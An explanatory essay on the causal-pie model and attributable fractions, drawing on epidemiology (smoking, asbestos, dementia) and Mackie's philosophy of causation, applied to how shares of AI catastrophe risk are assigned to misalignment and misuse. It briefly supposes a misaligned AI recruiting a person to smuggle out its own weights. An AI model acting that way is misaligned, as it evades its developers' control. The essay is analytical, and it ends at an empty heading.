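# Attributable fractions and the causal-pie model applied to AI catastrophe

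## What is the causal-pie model, and what is an attributable fraction?

The causal-pie model describes how several causes combine to produce one outcome. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced it in a 1976 article titled "Causes", and it is now standard in epidemiology, the study of how and why disease occurs in populations. An attributable fraction is the share of cases of a disease that epidemiologists assign to a particular cause, as when they say that smoking accounts for most lung cancer. A claim that misaligned AI systems account for some percentage of the risk of a global catastrophe has the same form. Whether such a claim makes sense depends on how the causes of the catastrophe combine.

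### Pies, slices and complements

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain the model with a light switch. The light needs a supply of power, good wiring, a working bulb and a switch in the right position. If any of the other conditions is missing, for example because a storm has brought down the power line, turning the switch does nothing. People single out the switch as the cause because it is usually the last condition to be met and often the only one they have to act on, but they start thinking about the bulb once it burns out.

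Each of the four conditions is a component cause. Together they form a sufficient cause, which is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the outcome. Rothman drew each sufficient cause as a pie and each component cause as a slice. Unlike in a pie chart, the width of a slice has no meaning. If only three of the four slices are present, the light stays off.

"Minimal" means that the set would no longer produce the outcome if any one component were missing. This requirement excludes irrelevant things such as the color of the lampshade, which doesn't affect whether the light comes on.

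Suppose a head injury permanently disturbs someone's balance, and many years later the person falls while walking on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury is one slice of the causal pie for the broken hip, and the ice, the shoes, a strong wind, the person's weight and the lack of a handrail may be others. The causal complements of any one slice are the other component causes in the pie, which it needs in order to have its effect. The complements of the head injury include ice that formed years after it. Rothman and Greenland say that the injury and the weather interacted, meaning only that both belonged to the same pie.

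Another person might break a hip in a car crash, on a dry day and with no head injury, which would be a different pie for the same outcome. A cause that is in every pie for an outcome is a necessary cause, and such causes are uncommon. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, give the example of the tuberculosis bacterium. Nobody gets tuberculosis without it, but many people carry it and never develop the active disease, so it is necessary but not sufficient. The head injury is neither necessary nor sufficient for a broken hip, and the same is true of most causes epidemiologists identify.

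A cause of this kind can still be well worth removing. A handrail might have prevented the broken hip even if no one had cured the balance disorder or cleared the ice. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019) point out in *Educational note* that prevention does not require a full list of the components, because blocking one of them is enough to disable the pie. The full list is almost never available. Smoking causes lung cancer in some smokers and not in others, and under the model, the others lack some other component, perhaps a genetic one. Rothman and Greenland concede that for biological effects most, and sometimes all, of the components are unknown.

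### Why the same cause can look strong or weak

Epidemiologists measure the strength of a cause by comparing risks. A risk is the probability that the outcome occurs within a stated period. The relative risk (RR) is the risk among people exposed to the cause divided by the risk among unexposed people. An RR of 1 means the two risks are equal, and an RR of 2 means the risk is twice as high among exposed people.

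In the pie model, an exposure can act only in people who already have its complements. Its RR therefore depends mostly on how common those complements are, and is not a fixed property of the exposure.

Kezios and Hayes-Larson (2023), in *Sufficient component cause simulations*, built a small teaching example with simulated people. In it, low education leads to dementia only in the 6% of people who also have its causal complements, the other pieces of the same pie. Separately, 10% of people have all the pieces of some other pie that causes dementia. People with more education can develop dementia only through these other pies, so their risk is 10%. People with low education develop dementia if they are in either group, so their risk is 6% plus 10%, minus the 0.6% who are in both, or 15.4%. The RR is 15.4 divided by 10, or 1.54.

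The first row of the table repeats that calculation. The other two rows change one number each and leave the mechanism alone.

| People with the complements of low education | People who complete another pie | Risk with more schooling | Risk with little schooling | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | 10% | 15.4% | 1.54 |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 6% | 1% | 1% | 6.94% | 6.94 |

In the second row the complements are more common, and low education looks like a much stronger cause. In the third row the complements are as common as in the first, but dementia from other pies is rare. This makes the RR's denominator smaller, so the RR is more than four times as high as in the first row. Shimonovich and colleagues make the same point with invented figures for active tuberculosis in two populations. The pies are identical in both, yet overcrowded housing on its own has an RR of 3.5 in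 one population and 2.0 in the other.

A component cause that is present in nearly everyone explains little of the variation in who gets a disease, even if the disease cannot occur without it. Phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that damages intellectual development, is a real example. It requires both certain gene variants and a diet containing plenty of phenylalanine, a component of ordinary protein. Almost everybody eats such a diet, but few people carry the variants. As Pearce and Vandenbroucke explain, genes therefore account for virtually all of the variation in who gets the disease and diet for almost none, even though doctors prevent it by changing the diet.

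### The attributable fraction

Pies and attributable fractions belong to different kinds of question. *Unraveling Causality*, a 2025 review of epidemiologic methods, contrasts "why does it happen?", which is the province of the pies, with "what if?". The attributable fraction is a "what if" number. It compares the risk people actually face with the risk they would face if one cause were absent and everything else stayed the same:

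attributable fraction = (actual risk − risk without the cause) / actual risk

The attributable fraction, also called the excess fraction, is the share of cases that would not have occurred by the end of the stated period had the cause been absent. If 25 people in a group fall ill and 20 would have fallen ill anyway, the fraction is 5/25, or 20%. The terminology is inconsistent. Rosen (2013), in *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable Fraction of Disease*, lists "excess fraction", "population attributable risk" and "etiologic fraction" as terms for the same quantity, but other epidemiologists reserve "etiologic fraction" for the share of cases in which the cause was part of the causal pie that produced the disease.

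An attributable fraction depends on the period it covers. *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* (Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a quantity that changes with time. For example, smoking may account for a good share of deaths from any cause in a group of sixty-year-olds over ten years, but it accounts for none over a hundred years, because everyone in the group would have died by then even without smoking.

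The most popular formula for the fraction in a whole population dates from 1953 and goes by the name of its author, Levin. It needs only two inputs: p, the share of people exposed, and the RR. Suppose unexposed people have a risk of r. Exposed people then have a risk of r × RR, and the average over the population is r × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Without the exposure everyone's risk would be r. Subtract that from the average, divide by the average, and r drops out:

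attributable fraction in the population = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Rosen uses the example of an imaginary town of 400 people, a quarter of whom smoke. Each year, 5% of nonsmokers and 10% of smokers get a certain disease, so p is 0.25 and the RR is 2. The formula gives an attributable fraction of 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Counting the cases gives the same answer. There are 15 cases among the 300 nonsmokers and 10 among the 100 smokers, for a total of 25. If nobody had smoked, there would have been 20 cases, which is 20% fewer.

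Among the smokers alone, the share is much higher. They have 10 cases and would have had 5 if they had not smoked, so the attributable fraction among the exposed is 50%. The general formula is (RR − 1)/RR, which does not depend on p. Both percentages are correct, and anyone who quotes one should say which group it refers to. The two can differ widely. Rosen takes an RR of 13.7 for lung cancer from the death rates of British doctors who smoked 15 to 24 cigarettes a day, which makes about 93% of lung cancer deaths among smokers attributable to smoking, wherever they live. For all men, the hypothetical fraction runs from 55.7% at Cameroon's rate of male smoking (9.9%) to 89.0% at Greece's (63.6%).

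A large share also doesn't imply a large number of deaths. In Rosen's figures for a million men in Cameroon, smoking accounts for 55.7% of lung cancer deaths (214 a year) and only 5.8% of heart disease deaths (384 a year), because heart disease is much more common. A share can also rise without the cause doing any more damage. In the dementia table, the attributable fraction among people with little schooling is 35% in the first row and 86% in the third. Low education adds almost the same amount of risk in both rows (5.4 and 5.9 percentage points), but the risk from everything else is much lower in the third.

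Levin's formula also requires exposed and unexposed people to be alike in every other respect that affects the outcome. When they are not, epidemiologists call the problem confounding. Kezios and Hayes-Larson ran a second simulation in which low education had no effect on dementia, but childhood poverty made both more likely. People with little schooling still had about 1.55 times the risk of dementia that others had. Using that figure in Levin's formula would attribute a share of dementia to low education, when the true share was zero. Talbot and colleagues avoid this error in their definition by comparing the population with itself as it would have been had nobody been exposed, rather than with the people who happened to be unexposed. Estimating the fraction is still difficult, because no one can observe the population as it would have been without the exposure.

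Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, raises a more basic problem with how people interpret the fraction. They read it either as the share of disease that a cause explains or as the share that would disappear if the cause were removed. On the first reading, they tend to assume that the shares add up to 100%, so that if known factors have a fraction of 25% for breast cancer, the other 75% must have unknown causes. That does not follow when causes work together, because the same case can be attributable to several of them and the fractions can sum to more than 100%. Levine considers the second reading sounder, but only if someone can name an intervention that would remove the added risk and change nothing else. A country might become thinner through better diets or through mass liposuction, and there is no reason to expect both to change death rates by the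 same amount.

### The sources of AI catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilization's direction. An AI catastrophe is any of these outcomes with AI systems among its causes. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, and the system may be working as designed. A structural cause is a background condition, such as competition between developers, that makes harm more likely without any one actor intending it.

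These definitions are close to those used at AI companies, but not identical. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count as misalignment only cases in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They classify harm that the system did not foresee separately, as mistakes. Levine notes that widening the definition of an exposure raises its attributable fraction, as long as the newly included people have a higher risk than those left out. For example, if the risk factor for breast cancer is defined as being over 15, the fraction is 100%. A broader definition of misalignment could raise its share of AI risk in the same way, without changing what anyone expects to happen.

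Shah and colleagues also warn that their areas of risk are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the model's numerical parameters. Misalignment and misuse would each be a slice of the same causal pie, as the ice and the head injury were for the broken hip, so filing the case under one heading would leave out a cause.

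It may not be possible to remove misalignment without also changing the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably follows instructions will also follow them for people who intend serious harm. They think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. But if they are right about current techniques, "the risk without misalignment" depends on how the misalignment was removed, which is the same objection Levine raised about obesity.

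Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% and adds that misalignment accounts for 60% of the risk. If the 60% is an excess fraction, the chance would be 4% in a world without misalignment but otherwise the same. Many listeners will instead take the forecaster to mean that misuse and all other causes together account for only the remaining 40%. The forecaster may have meant either of these, or only that misalignment would play some part in six out of ten catastrophes.

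## In what sense is something a cause if it needs other causes?

The idea behind the pies is older than Rothman's article. Eleven years earlier, in *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) asked what fire investigators mean when they conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that something else could have started a fire there, such as an overturned oil stove. They also know that the short circuit wasn't enough on its own, because it would not have set the house on fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

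### The INUS condition

Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the outcome. The larger condition is the whole set of circumstances that started the fire, including the short circuit, the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler.

The short circuit is insufficient because it cannot start a fire by itself. It is a necessary part of the set because the other circumstances would not have started a fire without it. The set is unnecessary because the stove could have started a fire without a short circuit, and it is sufficient because a house catches fire whenever the whole set is present.

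Mackie admits that "necessary" is slightly too strong a word here, since a dropped match might also have started the fire among the same flammable material. The definition requires only that the short circuit is not redundant, meaning that the rest of the set would not have started the fire without it or a substitute.

Let A be the short circuit and B everything else it needs to start a fire. Let C be the overturned stove and D everything else that the stove needs. If these are the only two ways for the house to catch fire, then:

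the house catches fire if and only if (A and B) or (C and D)

This formula represents two causal pies. Each bracket is a pie, "and" joins the slices within it, and "or" separates one pie from the next. B contains the causal complements of A. If the house could catch fire in a third way, the formula would need a third bracket.

We can know that A belongs in the formula without knowing the whole formula. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who it is.

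A necessary cause, such as the yellow fever virus, appears in every bracket of the formula. People therefore call the virus *the* cause of yellow fever, whereas eating sweets is only *a* cause of tooth decay. Within a single bracket, or pie, Mackie thinks it "quite arbitrary" to call one slice the main cause and another a secondary one when neither is redundant. If a catastrophe needed both misalignment and misuse, the formula would give no reason to rank one above the other.

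What counts as a slice also depends on what the person asking takes for granted, which Mackie calls the causal field. The virus is part of the answer to why some people get influenza. It cannot explain why only some of the people exposed to it get ill, because all of them encountered it. Likewise, someone who asks which misaligned AI systems would cause a catastrophe has already assumed misalignment, so the answer has to be other factors.

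### The cause of one particular fire

An INUS condition can be present without causing anything. For the short circuit to have caused this fire, Mackie also requires that it happened, that the other conditions it needed to start a fire were present, and that no other set of conditions sufficient for a fire was present. Investigators check the same points when they trace a fire's path and rule out other causes, such as the stove.

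The third requirement has an exception for other pies that contain the same cause. In Mackie's example, an injury during a match stops a cricketer from batting again, and his substitute in the field drops a catch that he would have taken. Either failure was enough to lose the match. Two pies were complete, but the injury was a slice of both, so it still counts as the cause of the defeat.

The requirement does rule out causes in other cases of overdetermination, where more than one sufficient cause is complete. Suppose lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the same spot. Each fails the requirement because the other's pie is complete. Only "the lightning or the cigarette", taken as a single factor, meets it. Mackie accepts this result because ordinary speakers also hesitate over such cases, and he leaves people free to adopt a rule that counts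 both as causes.

That is a reasonable account of how people talk, but it would be awkward for anyone counting cases, since a fire with two adequate causes would be counted under neither. Epidemiologists and lawyers have preferred other rules. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, count something as a cause of disease if, in at least one person, it belonged to the first pie to be completed, whether or not that person would later have become ill from another. Under the NESS test in law, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm, even if other such sets were also present.

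Mackie's account does better when there is a backup cause. Suppose Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their gang would have sent other members to do it. By a simple "what if?" test, Smith and Jones made no difference, since the crime would have happened anyway. In Mackie's analysis they caused it, because the backup pie was never complete. One of its slices was their failure to act, and they did act.

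### Telling causes from effects

Mackie's definition relies only on which conditions regularly occur with which others. Philosophers call this a regularity theory, and under such a theory it is hard to tell which of two things is the cause.

The fire formula shows why. Suppose the house is on fire and the stove's pie is incomplete. Then the other pie must be complete, so there was a short circuit. The fire and the incomplete stove pie are therefore together sufficient for the short circuit, and the fire is not redundant in that set. By the definition, the fire is at least an INUS condition of the short circuit. Mackie saw this problem in 1965 and noted that the reversal works whenever some set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for the supposed cause.

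One repair, which goes back to David Hume, is to require that causes come before their effects. This excludes simultaneous and backward causation by definition, which many people would accept. But it does not rule out cases where one kind of event regularly follows another without being caused by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) discusses an example from Mackie's 1974 book *The Cement of the Universe*, adapted from Bertrand Russell. Every day, factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock and workers in London go home a moment later, but the hooters do not cause the Londoners to leave.

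The Manchester hooters pass Mackie's test because their sounding and the Londoners' departure are effects of a common cause, the arrival of five o'clock. If the hooters sound and nothing else has set them off, it must be five o'clock. If the London factories also have whatever they need to release their workers at five, the workers leave. These three conditions are together sufficient for the Londoners' departure, and the hooters are not redundant among them. The simulated link between little schooling and dementia also arose from a common cause, childhood poverty.

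In his later work Mackie concluded that the regularity account was at best incomplete and that a cause must also have "causal priority" over its effect. As a first approximation, one event is causally prior to another if someone could in principle have prevented the second by preventing the first. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not keep anyone at work in London, so they fail this test. His final version does not mention what people could do. It requires that the cause was already fixed at some time when the effect was not, but Mackie did not think this analysis succeeded.

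In counterfactual theories, whether something is a cause depends on what would have happened without it. David Lewis proposed the most influential one in 1973, and regularity theories lost most of their following afterward. In the case of the hooters, the answer depends on how one imagines Manchester being silent. The Londoners would have gone home at five even without the hooters, but if the hooters were silent because it was not yet five, the Londoners would still be at work. A counterfactual theory has to exclude the second possibility by keeping the time of day fixed.

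These theories also have trouble with Smith and Jones, whose crime would have happened without them. Strevens therefore argues in *Mackie Remixed* (2007) that Mackie's account best handles cases in which one cause forestalls another. To repair its other faults, Strevens replaces "sufficient" with "causally sufficient". The revised theory describes how causes combine but no longer explains causation in terms of something else.

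Other philosophers have tried to save the more ambitious theory. Graßhoff and May (2001) proposed removing redundant pies as well as redundant slices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Whenever the pie containing the Manchester hooters is complete, so is the pie containing five o'clock and the London arrangements. The first pie can therefore be removed without leaving any departure unexplained, but the second cannot, because the Londoners go home at five o'clock even when the Manchester hooters are broken. This solution requires each effect to have at least two alternative causes. Michael Baumgartner developed it further, but in 2024 Andreas and Günther argued that his theory cannot both avoid presupposing causation and handle the standard test cases.

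Epidemiologists do not have to settle this dispute, because they do not need the pies to define causation. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs*, begin with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. They point out that the sound of a whistle can be sufficient for concluding that someone blew it, but the sound did not cause the blowing. In their framework, a set of conditions counts as a sufficient cause only if arrows lead from those conditions to the outcome, which excludes the whistle's sound and the Manchester hooters. But someone has to know, or assume, where the arrows go before drawing any pies.

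### Why the same facts can fit different pies

Statisticians usually express "what if?" questions through potential outcomes. Each person has one potential outcome with an exposure and another without it, and researchers can observe only one of them. Knowing both for everyone would show who would fall ill with the exposure and who would without it, but it would not reveal the causal pies.

A drug might cause a stroke in some people and prevent one in others. Strokes would then have three kinds of pie: pie 1 does not involve the drug, pie 2 includes taking it, and pie 3 includes not taking it. A person may have the complements (all the slices other than taking or not taking the drug) for any, all or none of these pies, which makes eight possible combinations. These combinations produce only four possible pairs of outcomes with and without the drug. The first column gives epidemiologists' names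 for these pairs.

| Type of person | Stroke with the drug? | Stroke without it? | Pies for which the person has everything else needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | Yes | Yes | 1; 1 and 2; 1 and 3; 2 and 3; or all three |
| Causal | Yes | No | 2 only |
| Preventive | No | Yes | 3 only |
| Immune | No | No | None |

Five of the eight combinations produce a doomed person. Suppose such a person takes the drug and has a stroke. If only pie 1 was available, the drug played no part in the stroke. If pies 2 and 3 were available, the drug brought on the stroke, although the person would have had one by another route without it. In both cases the person has a stroke with or without the drug, so even a perfect experiment that revealed both potential outcomes could not distinguish the cases. This is the sense in which *Unraveling Causality* calls the pie model "finer" than the counterfactual one.

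The pies themselves can also be ambiguous. VanderWeele and Robins imagine two poisons. The first alone kills by heart failure and the second alone by respiratory failure, but together they interact and kill by nervous system failure. Finding these three mechanisms takes knowledge of biology. Someone who looked only at who lives and who dies would draw two pies, one for each poison. The real difference in how people die is also lost under Rothman's strict definition, which requires a pie to be a minimal set so that it has no irrelevant slices. None of the three mechanisms qualifies. The nervous-system mechanism, for example, needs both poisons, but a minimal set cannot contain both because either is enough to cause death.

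VanderWeele and Robins add that the choice of pies may not be unique, even when every slice and every pie is needed. For example, suppose a light with three switches is on unless all three are up or all three are down. One set of pies that fits is "first up, second down", "second up, third down" and "third up, first down". Reversing "up" and "down" in each pie gives another set that fits equally well. When the first switch is up and the other two are down, the complete pie consists of the first and second switches in the first set, but the first and third in the other. Someone would have to inspect the wiring to tell which description was right, if either was.

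This freedom is limited, because in some cases every set of pies that fits the facts must contain one in which particular causes appear together. VanderWeele and Richardson study these cases in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*. In the simplest case, a person would fall ill with two exposures but not with either one alone. Some pie is complete when both exposures are present. If either exposure were not a slice of that pie, the pie would still be complete without it, and the person would fall ill from the other alone. So the pie must contain both. A forecaster who believes that misalignment and misuse would together produce a catastrophe in some imagined future, but that neither would alone, has to put them in the same pie.

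## Why can the shares of different causes add up to more than 100%?

When two causes belong to the same pie, removing either one prevents the outcome, so the same case counts toward both attributable fractions. The classic example is lung cancer among asbestos workers who smoke.

### Smoking and asbestos

The most familiar figures come from a 1979 study by Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman, described by the US Surgeon General (1985). The researchers followed the 17,800 members of an insulation workers' union, whose trade exposed them to asbestos. They focused on 8,220 men who had started working with it more than 20 years earlier and whose smoking habits they knew.

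The comparison group was 73,763 white men from an American Cancer Society study of a million people. None farmed or had studied beyond high school, and all had worked around dust, fumes, vapors, gases, chemicals or radiation, so they resembled the insulators more than the average American did. Follow-up ended in 1972 for the comparison group and in 1976 for the insulators, so the researchers raised the comparison group's death rates to match the national trend in lung cancer.

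These are the resulting deaths from lung cancer per 100,000 men per year:

| | No work with asbestos | Insulation workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsmokers | 11.3 | 58.4 |
| Smokers | 122.6 | 601.6 |

Virginia Commonwealth University reproduces a table from a 1984 medical journal with the same rates, rounded, and adds that they are standardized for age.

The insulators who smoked, in the bottom right corner, had a rate of 601.6. If they had not smoked, their rate would have been 58.4, assuming they were otherwise like the insulators who didn't. The share attributable to smoking is therefore (601.6 − 58.4)/601.6, or 90%. If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, their rate would have been 122.6, so the share attributable to asbestos is 80%. The two shares sum to 170%.

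Both percentages are correct. In the calculation for smoking, the men still breathe asbestos, and in the calculation for asbestos, they still smoke, so adding the results does not give the effect of removing both. Removing both would have lowered the rate to 11.3, a reduction of 98%.

The 58.4 is the least reliable of the four numbers. In a table of such studies, Muscat and colleagues (1995) list only four never-smokers among the insulators' 276 lung cancer cases, so the true rate could easily have been half as high or twice as high. The share attributable to smoking would then be 95% or 81%, respectively, and the sum would still be at least 160%.

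Later research has changed our understanding more. In *Asbestos, asbestosis, smoking, and lung cancer*, Markowitz and colleagues (2013) compared deaths from 1981 to 2008 among 2,377 male insulators and 54,243 blue-collar men who had not worked with asbestos. Chest X-rays let them separate the insulators with asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos, from those without it. The ASCO Post gives their results for all the insulators together. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a meta-analysis that pooled 17 studies published up to May 2015, also provides figures.

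The table compares these results with those from 1979. The three middle columns show the risk or death rate as a multiple of that among nonsmokers without asbestos exposure. For the pooled studies, the figures are odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when a disease is rare. The last three columns apply to people with both exposures and are calculated from the middle columns as before.

| Group | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both | Share due to smoking | Share due to asbestos | Sum |
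|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulators, 1979 study | 5.2 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 90% | 80% | 170% |
| Insulators, 2013 study | 5.2 | 10.3 | 28 | 81% | 63% | 145% |
| – without asbestosis | 3.6 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 75% | 28% | 103% |
| – with asbestosis | 7.4 | 10.3 | 36.8 | 80% | 72% | 152% |
| 17 pooled studies | 1.7 | 5.65 | 8.7 | 80% | 35% | 116% |

(The sums come from unrounded shares.)

The biggest change is for smokers who had worked with asbestos but did not have asbestosis. Markowitz and colleagues found that smoking and asbestos were roughly additive in these men, meaning each added about as much risk as it would have alone. The sum of 103% is too close to 100% to tell from the data whether the true figure is above or below it.

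Their results have drawn criticism, according to the review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019). The review treats asbestosis mainly as a sign of heavy exposure rather than a separate requirement for asbestos to cause cancer. It cites a British study of asbestos workers and a pooled analysis of 14 European and Canadian studies, in which men's combined risk from smoking and asbestos was close to the product of the separate risks. The amount of overlap between smoking and asbestos is therefore still in dispute and probably depends on how much asbestos people breathed.

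### Counting the cases

Pearce and Greenland (2023) give an invented example in *On causal and preventive interdependence*. Of 1,000 people who smoke and have worked with asbestos, 35 get lung cancer. One of them would have got it with neither exposure. Smoking without asbestos would have added 9 cases, and asbestos without smoking would have added 4, for a total of 14. Pearce and Greenland attribute the other 21 to smoking and asbestos acting together. They assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer and that nobody who would have got cancer from smoking alone would also have got it from asbestos alone.

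| Kind of case | Cases | Prevented by removing smoking alone? | Prevented by removing asbestos alone? | Times counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 21 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Smoking only | 9 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Asbestos only | 4 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Background | 1 | No | No | 0 |

Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%. Removing asbestos would prevent 25 of them, or 71%. The sum is 157%. (The manuscript prints 61% and 147%, but 25/35 is 71%.)

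As the last column shows, a case counts once for every cause whose removal alone would have prevented it, so the joint cases count twice and the background case doesn't count. The fractions for all the causes add up to the average number of times a case counts, which here is (2 × 21 + 9 + 4)/35 = 55/35, or 157%.

For two causes, the rule can also take this form:

sum of the fractions = 100% + (cases counted twice − cases not counted) / all cases

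In the example this is 100% + 20/35. The formula also works for the head and neck cancer figures that Rothman and Greenland made up for teaching, where the yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink and 12 for those who do both. Of the 12 cases among people who do both, 1 is background, 3 are due to smoking only, 2 to alcohol only and 6 to the combination. The formula gives 100% + 5/12, or 142%. Computed separately, the fractions are 75% for smoking and 67% for alcohol, which also add up to 142%.

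The formula also shows that two causes can work together without their shares adding up to more than 100%. The total exceeds 100% only if more cases are attributed to both causes than to neither. This is common among people with both exposures, but may not be in a whole population.

Suppose Pearce and Greenland's risks apply to 100,000 adults. A quarter of them smoke, and 1% of smokers and nonsmokers alike have worked with asbestos. There would be about 334 cases of lung cancer. Removing smoking would prevent 230 of them (69%) and removing asbestos would prevent 9 (3%), for a total of 72%. The biology is the same as before, but only 250 people have both exposures, so there are only about 5 joint cases, compared with 100 background cases in the whole population.

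When smoking and asbestos are in separate pies, an overdetermined case counts toward neither cause's share, because removing one cause leaves the other pie intact. If a cause prevents the disease in some people and produces it in others, its fraction reflects only the net effect, so we can't calculate it by simply counting the cases the cause produces.

The sum of the shares has no upper limit. Whenever the light in Rothman and Greenland's example is on, removing any one of its four component causes would have kept it off, so each has an attributable fraction of 100% and the four sum to 400%. Listing the fuse as a fifth cause would raise the sum to 500%.

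### How much cancer comes from work?

In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in an unpublished paper that occupational exposures accounted for as much as 40% of cancer. The paper was widely discussed, and many other scientists thought the figure was too high. Rothman and Greenland recount that some of them added up the percentages of cancer caused by smoking, diet and alcohol, and argued that much less than 40% was left for occupational exposures.

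The argument fails because a case can have more than one cause. If a smoker gets lung cancer after years of working with asbestos, the case counts toward the percentage for smoking and can still count toward the percentage for work. In the example with 35 cases, smoking accounted for 86%, so subtraction would leave at most 14% for asbestos, but the correct figure is 71%. Listeners make the same mistake when they conclude that the forecaster's 60% for misalignment leaves only 40% for all other causes.

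The 40% could still be wrong. To show that it was too high, the critics needed evidence about how many workers had been exposed to which substances, and how much the exposures had raised their risk. In a 1981 report on the causes of cancer, commissioned by the US government, Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated that occupation caused 4% of cancer deaths, with a range of 2% to 8%. That estimate is evidence against the 40% whatever the shares for tobacco and diet are.

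### Causes that are in every pie

If a cause is a slice of every pie for an outcome, its attributable fraction is 100%, because the outcome cannot occur without it. The fractions of two such causes add up to 200%.

Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that certain fowl develop only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains. Only one strain develops the trait, so this farmer regards it as genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds yellow corn and the rest white corn. Only the birds fed yellow corn develop the trait, so this farmer regards it as environmental.

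Each farmer is right about why the birds in one yard differ. But on both farms, every bird with yellow shanks would have lacked them if either its genes or its diet had been different. The fraction attributable to genes and the fraction attributable to diet are therefore both 100% on each. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and environment.

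These two kinds of percentage are easy to confuse, and confusing them can do harm. The British biologist Lancelot Hogben illustrated this with a parable in 1933. After years of siege, a city has run out of food with enough vitamins, and a million children are stunted. One biochemist has saved a private supply, on which four children grow normally. Official statisticians find that diet explains far less than 1% of the variation in the children's weight, because nearly all of them eat equally badly. They wrongly conclude that ending the siege would do next to nothing for the children.

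A fraction of 100% can also be trivial. A widely publicized claim in 1960 was that environmental factors cause as much as 90% of cancer. Rothman and Greenland call this an underestimate. If "environment" means everything that is not genetic, some part of it must be in every pie, and the fraction is 100% for any disease. They argue that the fraction for genes is also 100%, even for deaths by lightning, since inherited traits affect how likely people are to be outdoors in a storm. These fractions are 100% because the categories are so broad, so they don't help anyone decide what to remove. A fraction of 100% for one particular kind of corn is far more useful to a farmer who wants birds without yellow shanks.

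### Forcing the total to 100%

The shares in many published lists of causes still add up to about 100%. In *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, Krieger (2017) traces how several of these lists came about.

Doll and Peto's 1981 table gives best estimates of the share of cancer deaths due to each cause, including 35% for diet, 30% for tobacco, 10% for infection and 4% for occupation. The whole column adds up to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that the causes of cancer interact, and wrote that a "neat balance sheet adding up to 100%" would be inappropriate. But they ignored the problem on the grounds that any one method could prevent only a small proportion of deaths, which was a weak excuse when the table put diet at 35% and tobacco at 30%. They also hoped that nobody would add up the percentages, but Krieger finds that scientists and journalists have treated them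 as parts of a whole ever since.

Peto printed almost the same estimates again in 1985, this time with a line giving the total as "200 or more". He explained in a footnote that one cancer may have two or more causes, and that the figures known so far added up to about 100 only by coincidence.

A more recent case began in 2015, when Tomasetti and Vogelstein compared the lifetime risk of cancer in different tissues with the number of times those tissues' stem cells divide. They squared the correlation of 0.81 to get 65%, and concluded that chance mutations explain about two thirds of the differences in risk between tissues, which left only a third for environmental factors and inherited predispositions. Journalists turned this into the claim that most cancer is bad luck.

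In reply, Weinberg and Zaykin imagined a villain who exposes everyone in the United States to a new carcinogen that doubles the rate of every cancer in the study. Half of all cases would then be attributable to the carcinogen. But because the risk doubled in every tissue, the correlation would still be 0.81, and chance would still "explain" two thirds. An environmental cause can therefore account for half of all cases without reducing the share apparently due to chance.

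County Health Rankings, an influential American website, weights the causes of health so that they add up to 100%: 40% for social and economic factors, 30% for health behaviors, 20% for clinical care and 10% for the physical environment. Researchers who tested these weights found that the four factors together explained an average of 54% of the differences in health between counties in the same state, ranging from 2.7% in Arizona to 87.2% in Wyoming. The weights can still be a reasonable way to build a ranking, but they don't imply that better clinical care could prevent at most 20% of poor health.

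According to Krieger, the error persists because people habitually treat nature and nurture as rivals, as Francis Galton did in the nineteenth century. But Krieger overcorrects in stating that the shares of separate causes "necessarily must exceed 100%". In the population of 100,000 the shares came to 72%, and for smokers without asbestosis they came to nearly 100%. The shares can add up to any total, depending on how many cases count twice and how many do not count at all.

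Krieger recommends instead estimating the effect of one named change at a time. For example, one study estimated that a minimum wage of $15 an hour in New York City would have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths, or 4% to 8% of the total. Such an estimate meets Levine's demand for a specific intervention, and estimates for different policies don't have to add up to any particular total.

### Weighing pies instead of slices

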